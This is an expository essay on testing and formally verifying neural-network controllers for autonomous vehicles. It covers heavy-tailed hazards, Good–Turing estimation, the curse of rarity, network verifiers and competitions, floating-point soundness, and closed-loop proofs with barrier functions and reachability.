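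If the one missing category has probability p, testers need about 3/p recordings to be 95% sure of seeing it. But nobody knows p for a category that nobody has seen, so the engineers have to choose a value. They also have to choose how finely to divide the traffic. Roßberg and colleagues found a trade-off, because more categories require more data before the set counts as complete. But a broad category such as "stationary object in lane" could contain both an empty cardboard box and an overturned lorry, and a network that handles one may fail on the other.

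### A few hazards or thousands

How much testers gain from finding and fixing problems depends on how the total risk is divided among rare hazards. Two cars might each meet a situation they can't handle once every 100,000 miles. The first car could have ten such hazards, each arising once in a million miles, while the second has 10,000, each arising once in a billion miles. Counting failures alone would not distinguish the two cars, because their total failure rates are the same.

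Now suppose that engineers drive each car for m miles and fix every hazard the first time it appears. A hazard with rate p per mile stays hidden with probability e^(−pm), so the expected rate that remains is the sum of p·e^(−pm) over all hazards:

| Miles driven | Ten hazards, each at 10⁻⁶ per mile | 10,000 hazards, each at 10⁻⁹ per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 million | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
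| 1 billion | practically zero | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 billion | practically zero | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

After ten million miles, the car with ten hazards has become more than 20,000 times safer. The engineers working on the other car have found and fixed about 100 hazards, which has made it 1% safer. They would need a thousand times as much driving to match the first car's improvement.

Koopman made this argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk to a NASA workshop, by comparing two cars. Each meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles, but one draws from a pool of 100 possible surprises and the other from a pool of 100,000. After a billion miles of testing and repair, the second car still meets one every 1.01 million miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably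 safe.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show which of the two cars resembles a real one. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, but by 2026 he was more definite. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he says that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, and that many of them combine ordinary things in a new way. For example, a person may have a hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground, the car should stop and then continue when the way is clear. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A network trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs could still get this wrong.

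Combinations like these can make the tail heavier, but only if a network treats each one as a separate problem. If it learns from a few examples that people can hold signs, one fix may remove hundreds of hazards. The table is based on the assumptions that each fix removes exactly one hazard and that every fix works, and arithmetic can't settle whether either is true. The first assumption may make the tail look worse than it is. The second makes it look better, because fixes can fail. Koopman points to a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

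### Estimating what nobody has met

Testers have one clue to the shape of the tail, which is how often hazards repeat. In ten million miles, both of the imaginary cars have about 100 encounters with hazards. The car with ten hazards meets each one about ten times, while the car with 10,000 meets a new one almost every time. If a log is full of situations that occur only once, many more are probably still to come.

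The statistician I. J. Good turned this clue into a formula in 1953, following an idea he attributed to Alan Turing. Count the kinds of situation that have appeared exactly once, f₁, and divide by the number of observations, n:

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

For the car with 10,000 hazards, about 99 appear exactly once in ten million miles, and 99 divided by ten million gives 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, the same as the remaining rate in the table. Testers get this figure without knowing how many hazards exist or how common they are. (They have to go on logging a situation after engineers have fixed it, or repeats will look like single sightings.)

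*STADS* (2018) applies the formula to fuzzing, which looks for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs. After twelve hours of one test, the estimated probability that the next input would trigger new behaviour was 7 × 10⁻⁶. *STADS* treats this as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a security flaw, since most new behaviour is harmless. A security researcher can use the estimate to decide when to stop testing.

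The formula is harder to use for a learned system because somebody has to decide what counts as a kind of situation. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from situations that never appear in the data to those that appear fewer than some chosen number of times. They tried it on data from wearable motion sensors, which a model uses to recognise activities. One dataset had 14 kinds of situation when they counted only the activity, and 78 when they also distinguished the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. A larger share of the 78 had too little data. With still finer divisions, about 95% of what the model would meet in use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples.

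Pal and colleagues also found about 95% in hospital records, and conclude that the problem is general. But the hospital data covered only 275 admissions, divided by detailed diagnosis code, so most codes were bound to be rare. The model may also get thinly covered situations right. In the researchers' own formula, overall accuracy depends on both how common those situations are and how well the model does in them. The 95% therefore reflects how finely they divided the data at least as much as it reflects danger.

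The Good–Turing estimate is also unstable when the sample is small, as *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes, and it still requires many miles of testing. If even one hazard has appeared exactly once, the estimate is at least 1/n, so testers can't report a rate of new hazards below 10⁻⁸ per mile until they have driven 100 million miles. If none has, the estimate is zero, but there may still be hazards that the sample missed. A tester who wants 95% confidence still needs to drive 3/F miles.

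### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Rare events cause problems during training, before testing begins. Training changes a network's weights in small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of situations, calculates the direction in which each one would change the weights, and averages the results. This average estimates the gradient, the direction in which the network improves fastest.

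Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider training a model when only a tiny share of situations contains useful information about safety. The weight updates from the other situations cancel out in the long run but not within a single batch, and the remaining noise can obscure the signal from the rare events.

To see how bad this gets, let Y be the push that one situation gives to one weight, and let μ be its average. If the ordinary situations average to zero, software could replace their pushes with zeros and still get the right answer on average. Suppose also that Y² is typically as large for rare situations as for ordinary ones. Then the variance, a measure of noise, is

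- E[Y²] − μ² per situation when the software uses everything
- ρE[Y²] − μ² per situation when it uses only the rare events.

When only a fraction ρ of situations matters, a gradient estimate made from all situations has at least 1/ρ times as much noise as one made from only those that matter. If one situation in a million matters, the software needs at least a million times as many situations to get an equally precise estimate.

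The proof is correct, but its assumptions are strong. Liu and Feng expect the assumption about Y² to hold best at the start of training, when the weights are still random. The assumption that ordinary situations average to zero fits their own work, where they train simulated cars to provoke crashes and there is nothing to learn from uneventful driving. It fits a braking network less well, because the network learns from ordinary driving to recognise vehicles and judge distances, which also helps in an emergency. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly, and that the noise still grows sharply when ordinary driving contributes little.

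Engineers can show a network rare examples more often, but Liu and Feng report that the usual methods handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to one, while the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), they explain that training needs near misses as well as crashes, so that the network is rewarded for escaping and penalized for crashing. Even in a crash recording, the seconds before anything goes wrong may add only noise. As a controller improves, it also produces fewer crashes and near misses for the next round of training.

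Liu and Feng distinguish the problem of rarity from the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible cases grows exponentially as variables are added. To map an unknown function of d variables to within an error ε, a grid may need about (1/ε)^d points, which is the same problem as in the twenty-parameter test. Deep learning has made great progress against that curse. The board game Go has about 10³⁶⁰ possible states by their figure, yet networks play it better than any human. But every game of Go ends in a result the network can learn from, while almost every drive ends without incident. Rarity would be a problem even with a single variable. If a machine fails at random once in 100 million uses, it takes about 300 million trials without a failure to show that its failure rate is that low.

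They also argue that the shape of the tail is not essential, which seems to contradict Koopman. They are right about measuring a failure rate, since the car with ten hazards needs the same mileage as the car with 10,000. But the shape matters a great deal for repairing the car, as the table of hazards shows.

Liu and Feng propose, among other remedies, building networks that generalise better. People learn to drive in under 100 hours, without having seen an overturned lorry, because they already know about lorries and obstacles. A network with similar general knowledge might need very few rare events in training. But testers would still need just as many miles to confirm its death rate by driving alone, because the required mileage, 3/F, depends only on how often the car fails.

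## The case for proof: bounding what a network can output

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) agree with the sceptics that people cannot understand a large neural network by reading it. They conclude that software should do the reasoning instead, since a trained network is a fixed formula and software can prove theorems about it.

Most of these theorems have the same form. Let f be the network, A a set of inputs and B a set of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to prove that

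f(x) lies in B for every x in A.

For a braking network that receives distance and speed, A might contain every distance below 20 metres combined with every speed between 15 and 40 metres per second, and B might contain every command of at least 90% of maximum braking. Such a proof covers single commands, not the whole control loop.

The best-known property for image classifiers is adversarial robustness. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) defines it in the same way. A contains every image that differs from a chosen photograph by at most a small amount, and B requires the network to give all of them the same label.

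### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows how verifiers find such proofs. It has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x − 0.5), with output y = p − 2q.

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 0.6. This is easy to check by hand. Up to x = 0.5, q is zero and y = x. Beyond that, y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The output rises to 0.5 and then falls back to zero, so the specification holds. A large network has far too many pieces to check by hand, so verifiers calculate a limit that the output cannot exceed.

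The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of each neuron separately. Here p lies between 0 and 1, and q between 0 and 0.5. The output is largest when p is large and q is small, so y ≤ 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because no input gives both p = 1, which requires x = 1, and q = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. In a deep network, impossible combinations like this can loosen the limits at each layer until they are useless.

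Linear bound propagation avoids much of this by keeping track of how each neuron depends on x. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. No approximation is necessary for p, because x is never negative and so p = x. But the sum inside q can be positive or negative, which makes q an "unstable" neuron. For any slope a between 0 and 1, the line a(x − 0.5) never rises above q, so

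y ≤ x − 2a(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2a)x + a.

With a = 0, the right-hand side is x, which can reach 1, so the method does no better than interval arithmetic. With a = 0.5, x cancels and the limit is 0.5, which is the true maximum. For other slopes, the limit is the larger of a and 1 − a.

In a real network, verifiers have to choose a slope for every unstable neuron. They adjust these slopes by following the gradient, much as training adjusts weights. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct limit, so a bad choice can only make the limit looser.

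When even the best slopes leave the limit too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. If it splits the example at x = 0.5, then y = x on the left and y = 1 − x on the right, and neither exceeds 0.5. If the limit on a part is still too loose, the verifier splits that part again, until it has proved every part or found an input that breaks the specification. With exact arithmetic, a well-designed version of this method is complete for ReLU networks, because only linear formulas remain once the verifier fixes every unstable neuron as on or off.

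Splitting the input range works well for a few inputs but badly for thousands of pixels, so verifiers often split on neurons instead. One branch assumes that q is off and the other that it is on. By itself, this does not help. With q off, y = x, and x still ranges up to 1. The verifier must also use the fact that q is off only when x ≤ 0.5. Akinwande and colleagues describe how a method called β-CROWN adds this condition to the limit with a multiplier β, which must be at least zero. In the example, this gives

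y ≤ x + β(0.5 − x).

In this branch the added term is never negative, so the limit remains correct, and β = 1 lowers it to 0.5. The branch with q on works the same way. Verifiers can process many branches at once on a graphics processor, which is one reason these methods have scaled well.

### What NP-completeness rules out

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Once a violation is found, it is easy to confirm by running the network on that input, but no known method finds violations quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

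The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In Manino and colleagues' version, each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", for example, fails only when x₁ and x₂ are false and x₃ is true, so the neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The network has one such neuron for each condition and subtracts all their outputs from 1, so the result is 1 only if every condition holds.

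The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, which the network can check because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at those two values. A verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches 1 has then solved the puzzle. (Manino and colleagues noticed that the corresponding check in the 2017 proof excluded no inputs at all, and their formula repairs it.)

This result concerns the worst case. If most computer scientists are right, every complete verifier will take impractically long on some networks. Networks trained to brake or to recognise signs may not be among them, and a verifier may not have to check all 2³⁰⁰ patterns. The two-neuron example has four patterns in principle, but p never needs to be off, so the verifier considers only two.

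Each split also tightens the limits on other neurons, and often fixes them as on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons frequently fixed all the rest. One of their longest proofs, for a network with 300 ReLUs, took 50 hours and about 550,000 splits, a negligible fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations.

### Collision advice for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Like the networks that Christensen and colleagues checked, the prototype's 45 networks compress a table of collision-avoidance advice. Together they take up less than three megabytes, compared with more than two gigabytes for the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five measurements as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of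 both. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It lets a neuron's values temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairs them, and it splits on a neuron only after five repairs. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. The researchers then tried to prove ten more demanding properties:

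| Property | Result | Computing time, excluding timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no verdict for 4 | 4.6 days |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, in certain conditions (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
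| Six properties of single networks, such as advising a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left | Four proved, one false, one without a verdict | 4.2 days |

The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they sometimes keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. The researchers later accepted this behaviour, so the specification had been too strict. A specification that is too lenient would be more dangerous, because a verifier can prove that a network meets it without anyone noticing the problem.

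The study was an early success for verification, and its networks have since become a standard test for new verifiers. By 2026, three verifiers could answer all 186 standard questions about them within the 116-second limit per question, often in a few seconds.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Those results come from an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each question, a verifier receives a network and a property, and must either prove that the network satisfies the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. All the verifiers run on hardware of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks.

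The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the slopes, splits and multipliers described above. It answered 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the judges found none of its answers wrong.

The overall figure hides large differences. Almost a third of the questions concerned text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and the winner answered all of those. Its results on some of the other networks were:

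| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Answered by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Artificial networks with two inputs | up to 67 million | 32 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

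Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. A network with 67 million parameters but only two inputs can be easy, because a verifier can divide up the input range. Vision transformers are difficult even when they are small, because they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The transformer and CIFAR-100 tests leave out questions that a basic method could answer, so their percentages would probably be higher for randomly chosen images.

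All 36 of the winner's answers for the traffic-sign networks were counterexamples, in which a slightly altered image changed how the network classified the sign. No verifier proved that any of these networks would classify a sign correctly under every permitted change.

Verifiers are programs too, so they can have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample; the winner gave one. Wrong proofs can be hard to spot. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any other verifier. But the designers had removed most of the questions with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier that always answered "proved" could have scored just as well. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

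Engineers can make a network easier to verify by training it to resist small changes in its input, but it then becomes less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers had to withstand changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. It labelled 57% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% would keep the right label under every such change. Larger networks can also be harder to verify. In a pair of classifiers trained to resist smaller changes, 14.3% of the questions about the wider network timed out, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one.

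These methods are closer to handling some real driving systems than others. NVIDIA's early steering network, with 250,000 parameters, was smaller than many networks in the competition. But today's general-purpose robotics models have billions of parameters. One with two billion would be about 14 times the size of VGG16 and more than 25,000 times the size of the transformers that the verifiers struggled with. The gap does not seem to be closing, since VGG16 has been in the competition since 2022 and was already the largest network in the previous year's competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

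The VGG16 proofs are also much narrower than a safety guarantee for a car. Each proof covers only limited changes to the pixels of one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel.

Proof is therefore feasible for small networks that take in a few measurements. Both obstacles that Jackson and colleagues named remain for large networks that process camera images. These networks are too big, and nobody has a clear specification for perception.

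### Proofs about formulas and proofs about programs

Most of these proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round after each operation. Networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Because of the rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the same network can give different outputs on different hardware.

Manino and colleagues illustrate the problem with SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. Proving from the formula that the output never falls as the input rises therefore does not prove it for the program.

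Such tiny errors often make no difference. The two-neuron network has a proven maximum of 0.5 and a permitted maximum of 0.6, so an error in the seventh digit is harmless. But errors can build up over millions of operations, and Manino and colleagues cite research in which such errors were large enough to invalidate many safety proofs.

The 2026 competition seems to have produced a borderline case with a network for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Out of 50 properties, the winner reported 34 as proved, while two other verifiers each reported 17 as false. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property received both verdicts, yet the judges penalised none of the three verifiers. Their rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the specification only if the output may be off by up to 0.0001.

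Even the ACAS Xu results are not strictly proofs about exact numbers, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they say this does not guarantee soundness.

One solution is to verify the program that runs the network. To test whether existing tools can do this, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 short C programs with known correct verdicts. The programs range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers established the verdicts for many of the simplest programs by trying every possible 32-bit input.

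They then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on the programs. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, the wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at once, and supplying code for the mathematical functions hardly helped. Most of them improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the test was released, but they remain far behind the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

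A more promising approach is to widen each limit slightly as it is calculated, to allow for rounding errors. PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition, answering 79% of the questions in the main track, and its developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But it can also use a graphics processor, for which they make no such claim, and the published results do not show how many of its proofs allow for rounding.

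## The case for proof: keeping the whole control loop in safe states

A car can crash even when its braking network meets its specification. For example, the specification might require at least 90% of maximum braking within 20 metres of an obstacle. If full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop, so braking hard at 20 metres is too late. The specification does not keep the car out of states where no command can prevent a crash.

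A proof that the car never crashes has to combine the network with equations for the car's motion. Software can follow the possible states forward in time or search for a set of safe states that the car never leaves.

### Following every possible state

To calculate a reachable set, software begins with all the allowed starting states. It bounds the network's commands over those states, using the bound propagation that verifiers apply to single networks. It then puts the states and commands through the equations to get a set that contains every state the car could be in one step later, and repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets contains a crash, no allowed start leads to one within the period covered.

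Exact sets are usually too hard to calculate, so the software makes each one slightly too large. This keeps the method sound, but a set that includes a crash state is inconclusive, because the car may be unsafe or the set may just be too large.

The looseness can grow quickly, because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. For example, suppose a system has one state x, its controller outputs u = −0.5x, and its next state is x + u. If x starts somewhere in [−1, 1], its range halves at every step, because x + u = 0.5x, and after ten steps it is about [−0.001, 0.001].

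Interval arithmetic gives a very different answer. If x lies in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the sum lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. To reach 1.5, x would have to be 1 while u was 0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 when x is 1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it treats x and u as independent. The same error multiplies the range by 1.5 at each step, so after ten steps the range is about [−58, 58], and a controller that settles almost at once appears unstable.

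The remedy is to carry formulas forward instead of ranges. Bound propagation might show that a real network's output always stays within 0.01 of −0.5x. The next state is then within 0.01 of 0.5x. Each step halves the error from earlier steps and adds at most 0.01, so the total error never exceeds 0.02. After ten steps the range is about [−0.021, 0.021].

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools that preserve the link in this way. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which express all the state variables as polynomials in shared parameters, so two variables that depend on the same parameter stay linked. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial in the starting state and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

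CLIPPER, a tool built by Akinwande and colleagues, joins the network and the equations for all the time steps into one large formula and passes linear bounds through it. This takes a lot of computation, so CLIPPER first tries a cruder method that encloses the states in a box at each step and discards the links between steps. It does the full calculation only for the steps where that method fails.

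Boxes overestimate a set of states when it rotates. An upright box around a square that has turned by 45 degrees is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. If this happens at each of ten steps, the box ends up 32 times as wide, although the true set has not grown. CLIPPER reports its results as boxes, and Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA did better on vehicles that turn.

When the sets are too loose, tools can split the starting states into smaller pieces and follow each piece separately. CLIPPER can also split the states at a later step, or split on a neuron. On the standard benchmarks it never split on a neuron, because most of the looseness came from the equations of motion, which can be harder to analyse than a small controller. In a network with 500 neurons, the first pass found only seven unstable ones.

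### Proofs without a time limit

A reachable set that covers five seconds does not rule out a crash in the sixth. For the system above, a short argument covers all future time because it applies to every step. Each step halves x, which divides x² by four. The state therefore always moves closer to zero and can never leave [−1, 1].

Here x² serves as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target. For a system that moves continuously and has its target at x = 0, the function V must meet these conditions:

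- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else.
- V̇(x) < 0 everywhere except at the target, where V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves.

If these conditions hold throughout a region where V ≤ c, the system can't leave that region, because V would have to rise above c. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) adapts the conditions to systems with disturbances, such as friction or an outside force of limited size. The adapted conditions require V to fall whatever the disturbance does, except within a small distance of the target. The system then comes close to the target and stays close, though it may never settle exactly there.

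A car in traffic has no single state to settle into and only has to stay out of danger. A barrier function, also called a barrier certificate, is designed for this. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use a version called a control barrier function, B, with two conditions:

- B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
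- In every state where B(x) ≥ 0, some available command gives Ḃ(x) ≥ −αB(x), where α is a positive constant.

The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. With suitable commands, a system that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

For the braking car, let a be the maximum deceleration. A suitable function is

B = d − v²/(2a),

which is the distance that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. If the controller brakes with deceleration u, B falls at a rate of v(1 − u/a). Under full braking it does not fall at all. Suppose that a = 8, α = 1 and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, so that it needs 25 metres to stop. At 45 metres from the obstacle, B is 20 and the car need not brake yet. At 35 metres, B is 10 and the car must use at least half its braking power. At 25 metres it must brake fully.

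This type of barrier function proves only that a safe command always exists. To prove a particular network safe, engineers must also show that it always outputs one. Otherwise they have to check its commands while the car is driving.

It is easy to find B for one braking car, but much harder for a drone or a robot arm. Researchers therefore train a neural network to act as V or B. Wei and colleagues proceed as follows:

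1. Sample many states from the region of interest.
2. Train one network as V and another as the controller, with a penalty wherever V is not positive or does not fall fast enough.
3. Divide the region into boxes and calculate, for each box, the worst value that each condition could take there. If the result is inconclusive, split the box and try again.

The proof depends only on step 3, because training just proposes a candidate. Learned functions can also cover more states than traditional ones. For an upright pendulum, the proof with a two-layer network covered 72% of the states under consideration, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller.

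Step 3 runs into the curse of dimensionality, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Wei and colleagues prove a worst-case limit of this form. In practice their software does much better, because it can leave the boxes large wherever a condition holds comfortably. But the time needed to check that V falls still rose from under a second to most of a working day:

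| System | State variables | Time on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Upright pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Drone that moves in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

V was a two-layer network in all four cases. The systems also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of the extra variables.

Verification time can depend less on the size of the network than on the number of regions the software must examine. Vertovec and colleagues verified a barrier function with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal, a general-purpose solver, timed out on the same problem. A smaller barrier function for another system, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, took 36 minutes because the software had to examine about three million regions.

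### Dividing the proof between the physics and the network

Engineers can also prove a theorem about the physics that doesn't involve a network, and then work out what a network must do for the theorem to apply. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* does this in differential dynamic logic, a language for reasoning about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. In this logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the system α. The program KeYmaera X checks proofs written in this logic.

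The researchers introduce the method with a very simple car. Its position p must stay above zero, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, making a new decision at least every T seconds. The controller may choose any velocity for which

p + Tv > 0.

If p is positive before a decision, this rule keeps it positive until the next one. By induction, p stays positive after any number of decisions, so the car is safe for as long as it drives. For a network that chooses v from p, engineers only have to prove that whenever p > 0, the output satisfies p + Tv > 0. Ordinary network verifiers can check this kind of statement about a network's inputs and outputs. Together with the theorem about the physics, that proof guarantees the safety of the whole loop with no time limit.

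The real case study concerns a car that follows another on a single motorway lane. The car in front may brake as hard as its brakes allow at any moment. The car behind can rely only on a weaker, guaranteed level of braking, and it may take up to T seconds to react. Let x₁ and v₁ be the position and speed of the car behind, x₂ and v₂ those of the car in front, L the length of a car, b the guaranteed braking and B the maximum braking. The theorem always permits the car behind to brake. It may hold its speed only if

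x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + Tv₁ + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B).

The car behind must still be able to stop in time if it drives on for T seconds before braking and the car in front brakes as hard as possible now. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, b is 5, B is 8, T is one second and a car is 5 metres long, their positions must be at least 69 metres apart. The gap must be larger if the car behind is to accelerate. The proof in KeYmaera X holds for any values of these quantities within broad limits, and for a journey of any length.

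The researchers trained two networks to choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating, and neither satisfied the condition. For the first, the verifier found 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours. The researchers then ran simulations starting from one example in each region. They saw 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

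The first network had trained in a simulator where the car in front rarely braked hard, so it had little chance to learn to respond. In a separate test, the network drove from 1,000 starting points at which a crash was still avoidable. The car in front made an emergency stop, and the network's car had only the guaranteed braking. The network's car crashed in 99.6% of the runs.

The researchers added sudden emergency stops to the second network's training. This network drove 1,000 test runs without a crash, but the verifier then found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Many of these were real dangers, as simulations from the examples produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked hard. The network had only two layers of 16 neurons, so it did not fail because it was too large to analyse.

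A few of the crashes seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking car in front, the car crashed even when it braked immediately. The researchers traced this to the simulator, which updated the cars' positions in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, braking immediately prevented these crashes, although the network's own choices still led to a crash in almost all of the cases.

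The simulator's controls also differed from the written specification. By default, "brake" lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. The theorem did not apply to networks trained with those settings, so the researchers had to train their own.

### What closed-loop tools could prove in 2026

The widest comparison of tools for whole control loops is ARCH-COMP, a friendly annual competition. In the 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, which is tiny compared with the networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation.

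The proved system with the most state variables was a quadrotor, a four-propeller drone with 12 state variables and a controller with 192 hidden neurons. The drone starts level, with its position and velocity anywhere within 0.4 of zero along each axis. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within a five-second flight. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide. The benchmark has no wind, obstacles or measurement errors.

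The competition's driving benchmark is also narrow. All four tools proved that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds when the car ahead slows down. But the cars start at least 79 metres apart, and the one in front is initially faster.

Several problems remained difficult. In the cart-and-pole benchmark, the network makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, which gives errors many chances to build up. CORA could prove the specification only for starting ranges 40% as wide as intended. No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft obeys a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target, although simulations suggested that it does. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, though JuliaReach had become faster and finished one proof in 14 minutes instead of 40.

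The training method can make a proof much easier. Two of the benchmark's networks steer a robot around the same obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to complete the proof for the network with standard training, and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, after replacing continuous motion with separate time steps. Eight of the 12 specifications held in this version, and CLIPPER proved six of them:

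| System and specification | State variables | Hidden neurons | Period covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps a safe distance | 6 | 100 | 5 s (50 steps) | 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring stays within limits | 4 | 300 | 20 s (20 steps) | 0.7 s |
| Rotating body avoids certain states | 6 | 192 | 3 s (30 steps) | 3.5 s |
| Small vehicle reaches a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s (50 steps) | 79 s |
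| Robot avoids an obstacle, set-based training | 4 | 128 | 6 s (30 steps) | 106 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 128 | 6 s (30 steps) | 865 s |
| Quadrotor reaches an altitude | 12 | 192 | 5 s (50 steps) | No proof |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 s (40 steps) | No proof |

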